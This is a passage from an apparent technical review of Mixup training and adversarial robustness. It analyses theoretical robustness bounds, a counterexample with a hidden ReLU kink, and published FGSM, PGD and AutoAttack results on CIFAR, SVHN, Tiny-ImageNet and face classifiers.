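The product ‖x‖ |cos| equals |f(x)|/‖∇f‖. For a linear model this is the distance from x to the decision boundary, and for a network it is the first-order estimate of that distance. The radius for each example is therefore E[a] times its estimated distance to the boundary. E[a] is always below one half, and at α = 1 it is one third. To first order, the theorem therefore covers only attacks too small to change the prediction, and it limits how much they can raise the loss.

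The radius also depends on the network, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues note. In the earlier example, where the second input is always zero, the exact Mixup loss is the same for f(x) = 2x₁ and f(x) = 2x₁ + 100x₂, but the distance to the boundary is 1 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The theorem still holds for the second, with a radius of 0.0067 instead of 0.33. A low Mixup loss therefore does not guarantee robustness at any radius chosen in advance.

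Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured the cosine for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on 100 random points in ten dimensions labelled by a linear rule. The smallest |cos| rose from 0.0000227 before training to 0.0611 afterwards. With α = 1, the value after training gives a radius of about 2% of the length of the shortest input. Using the smallest cosine is pessimistic, because several points had values above 0.8, and their individual radii would be more than a quarter of the input's length.

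They explain the rise by noting that once every example is classified correctly, the logistic loss keeps falling as |f(x)| grows, and a larger cosine increases |f(x)|. But a larger gradient also increases |f(x)|, and it leaves the radius unchanged. The argument also applies to ordinary training, so the rise is not specific to Mixup.

Natural images may give much smaller values. For an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, Jakubovitz and Giryes found that DeepFool needed an average perturbation of 1.21% of the image's length. One third of that is 0.4%.

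The smallest cosine tends to shrink as the training set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a point nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Theorem 3.2 avoids this problem for logistic regression by letting points with large cosines compensate for the others. It assumes that a fixed share of inputs have a cosine of at least τ for every weight vector that minimises the approximate Mixup loss. A constant then replaces the smallest cosine, with probability approaching one as the training set grows.

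That constant may be small too. If half of the inputs have a cosine of at least 0.25 and the errors |p − y| range from 0.01 to 0.5, the formula gives 0.0017, well below the 0.0611 from the experiment. The value is low because confident predictions have small errors and therefore contribute little to the bound.

### Two approximations

The theorems compare two Taylor approximations, but users minimise the exact Mixup loss and attackers raise the exact loss. For logistic regression, the comparison extends easily to the exact losses. The loss is a convex function of the input, so its average over all blends is at least its value at the average blend. With centred data, the average blend for x is (1 − E[a])x, whose logit is exactly the one an attacker can reach with a perturbation of length r. The exact Mixup loss is therefore at least the exact adversarial loss. In the two-point example, they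 are 0.320 and 0.234 respectively.

For ReLU networks, the exact version can fail. Take the training inputs (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label 0, and the network

f(x) = 2x₁ − 100 ReLU(x₂ − 0.1|x₁|)

A ReLU network without biases can compute this function. The second term is zero at both training inputs and at every blend of them, so the exact Mixup loss is again 0.320. All the conditions of Theorem 3.3 hold, and r is 1/3. But moving the first input to (1, 0.33) changes its logit from 2 to about −21 and raises its loss to about 21. A move of 0.12 in x₂ reaches the boundary. The gradient at the training input does not reflect the nearby kink, and no blend crosses it.

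Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested the approximation of the adversarial loss on the two-moons data with attacks of length 0.5, and found it close to the exact value for a logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network. This may not hold for image classifiers, which have thousands of input dimensions along which a kink in the network's function could lie. The researchers claim protection only against small attacks, which they associate with single-step methods, and leave larger multi-step attacks to future work.

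### One-step and multi-step attacks

In experiments, Mixup helps against FGSM. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained two wide ResNets on SVHN, and the Mixup network was more accurate on 1,000 attacked test images. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, tested ordinary Mixup and their own variant, which blends the internal activations of two examples at a randomly chosen layer. Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, compared several mixing methods, with perturbations of up to 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-100 and 4 on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under FGSM.

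| Study | Dataset and network | No mixing | Mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | 36.32% | 71.51% | 77.50% |
| Verma and colleagues | SVHN, Wide ResNet | 21.49% | 56.98% | 65.91% |
| Verma and colleagues | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet18 | – | 40.70% | 44.96% |
| Kim and colleagues | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet18 | 11.11% | 29.91% | 26.91% |
| Kim and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 36.08% | 43.40% | 39.30% |
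| Kim and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet18 | 8.15% | 11.32% | 10.75% |

Mixup beat ordinary training in every direct comparison, but the gain ranged from 3 to 35 percentage points. Results also differ on whether Manifold Mixup is better or worse than ordinary Mixup.

Training methods that improved accuracy on clean images did not reliably improve it under FGSM. Puzzle Mix, by Kim and colleagues, combines the most informative regions of two images. On CIFAR-100 with the wide network, it cut the clean error from 21.14% to 15.95% but left accuracy under FGSM almost unchanged, at 36.29%. CutMix also lowered the clean error, to 17.50%, but its accuracy under FGSM was 20.66%, far below that of ordinary training.

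The gains largely disappear under stronger attacks. Verma and colleagues report that Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve robustness to PGD, although they give no figures. On CIFAR-10 under FGSM, their Mixup network reached 71.51% accuracy, compared with 56.10% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. But adversarial training gave 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD in Mądry and colleagues' tests, so the FGSM ranking is misleading.

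To check for gradient masking, Verma and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD with no limit on the total perturbation. Accuracy fell to 1% with Mixup and 0% with Manifold Mixup, which they take as evidence that masking was not the main reason for their FGSM results. The check rules out gradients that are useless at every step, but the loss could still be strongly curved, which would also produce high accuracy under FGSM and low accuracy under PGD.

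The robustness comparison in *S²-FracMix*, from 2026, still uses only FGSM, the weaker test. The new method has an error of 72.52% on CIFAR-100 under this attack, compared with 75.66% for AdAutoMix and 88.24% for CutMix.

### Why direction matters

Verma and colleagues did not expect full robustness, because Mixup trains the network only in directions from one example towards another, while an attacker can choose any direction. They suggested that Mixup's blends might still overlap with some adversarial perturbations. This could help against FGSM, which tries only one perturbation per image.

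The distances support this explanation. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. The form of Mixup that keeps the original label moves an image about 6.5 on average at α = 1, assuming that pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Mixup therefore moves images much further than the attacker does, but in directions largely unrelated to the network's weaknesses. To first order, a step in a random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically changes the loss about 55 times less than an equally long step along the gradient.

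In the example with the hidden kink, the training data do not vary at all in the direction of the attack. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 do vary in every direction, but R₂ weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. Neighbouring pixels usually change together, so R₂ gives little weight to fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel, which an attacker can use freely.

### Mixup as directional adversarial training

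In *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019) relate Mixup to adversarial training without a Taylor expansion. They prove that the Mixup loss can be rewritten exactly so that each input moves towards a random example but keeps its original label. They call training of this kind, with any distribution of distances, directional adversarial training (DAT). Zhang, Deng and colleagues later used the same rewriting of the Mixup loss for their Taylor expansion.

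In the thesis *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, which covers the same work, Archambault (2020) defends the comparison by arguing that most moves lead towards another class. With ten equally common classes, nine out of ten partners belong to a different class from x. However, standard adversarial training searches for a perturbation that raises the loss, whereas DAT chooses its direction without using the network. The equivalence is exact, but it does not show that Mixup protects against an attacker who searches for such a perturbation.

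The DAT view also led to a new method, Untied MixUp, which lets the label weights differ from the input weights. Every DAT scheme has an equivalent Untied MixUp scheme. On CIFAR-10, the best version Archambault and colleagues found had a test error of 4.175%, compared with 4.172% for Mixup. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 21.863% for Untied MixUp and 21.942% for Mixup. The near-tie on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising because, in DAT form, Mixup moves an input 32% of the way to its partner on average and the chosen Untied MixUp scheme moves it 29%. Archambault and colleagues measured only test error and ran no attacks, so they did not test whether this kind of adversarial training improves robustness.

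### Adding adversarial perturbations

Mixing and adversarial training can be combined. Puzzle Mix already computes the loss-input gradient to find the important regions of an image, so Kim and colleagues reuse it to create adversarial perturbations without computing another gradient. Each image has a 10% chance of receiving one. The method starts from random noise, takes an FGSM step, limits the change in each pixel to 10 levels out of 255, and shrinks the perturbation by a random factor. It then mixes the images as usual.

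On CIFAR-100 with the wide network, this raised accuracy under FGSM from 36.29% to 52.82% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. However, accuracy under seven steps of PGD was only 9.82%. Removing the random shrinking raised accuracy under FGSM by another 4 points but lowered it by 1 point under PGD.

Kim and colleagues also compared several mixing methods under PGD with a limit of 4 levels, and Puzzle Mix was the most robust. But they used the version of Puzzle Mix with added perturbations, and the other methods had none, so the comparison does not show that its way of mixing helps against PGD.

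Perturbing images more often strengthens the effect but lowers clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, raising the probability of perturbation from 0 to 30% increased accuracy under FGSM from 7.30% to 20.24% and reduced clean accuracy from 62.42% to 59.48%.

Using adversarial perturbations throughout training gives much better results. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, the adversarially trained Swin transformer reached 56.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its training recipe included Mixup. Mixup does not prevent adversarial training from working, but we can't tell whether it helped without results from the same recipe without Mixup.

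### Results under AutoAttack

Only one AutoAttack study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test Mixup without adversarial training, and it found that Mixup made networks less robust. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained face classifier to reconstruct the faces it was trained on. Mixup was a strong defence, reducing the success rate of an inversion attack on one network from 85.93% to 10.93%. They then used AutoAttack to check whether this protection reduced adversarial robustness.

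They fine-tuned ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 on two sets of celebrity photographs, with α = 2.5 for Mixup. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at two limits on the change to each input value.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 96.39% | 84.7% | 5.6% |
| | Mixup | 94.64% | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 97.11% | 94.5% | 26.0% |
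| | Mixup | 97.75% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 91.78% | 70.7% | 3.7% |
| | Mixup | 87.67% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 89.91% | 84.3% | 18.7% |
| | Mixup | 89.34% | 73.7% | 0.0% |

At the smaller limit, Mixup lowered robust accuracy by 8.7 to 11.8 percentage points. Lower clean accuracy can't explain the whole loss, because the DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub was slightly more accurate on clean images with Mixup and still lost 8.7 points. At the larger limit, Mixup removed what little robustness the ordinary networks had. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both limits are smaller than 1/255, one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

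The clean and robust figures probably come from different sets of images. At an even smaller limit of 0.00001, the ordinary DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub had a robust accuracy of 98.9%, above its clean accuracy of 97.11%, which would be impossible on the same images. Small differences between the clean and robust columns are therefore unreliable, but the drop with Mixup appears in all four pairs of networks.

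The result may also depend on α. Zhang, Lan and colleagues set it to 2.5 because that value protects against model inversion. At 2.5, Mixup produces more blends near the midpoint between two images than it does at the usual values of 1 or below. They also tested only face classifiers, while the studies that found gains under FGSM used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet.
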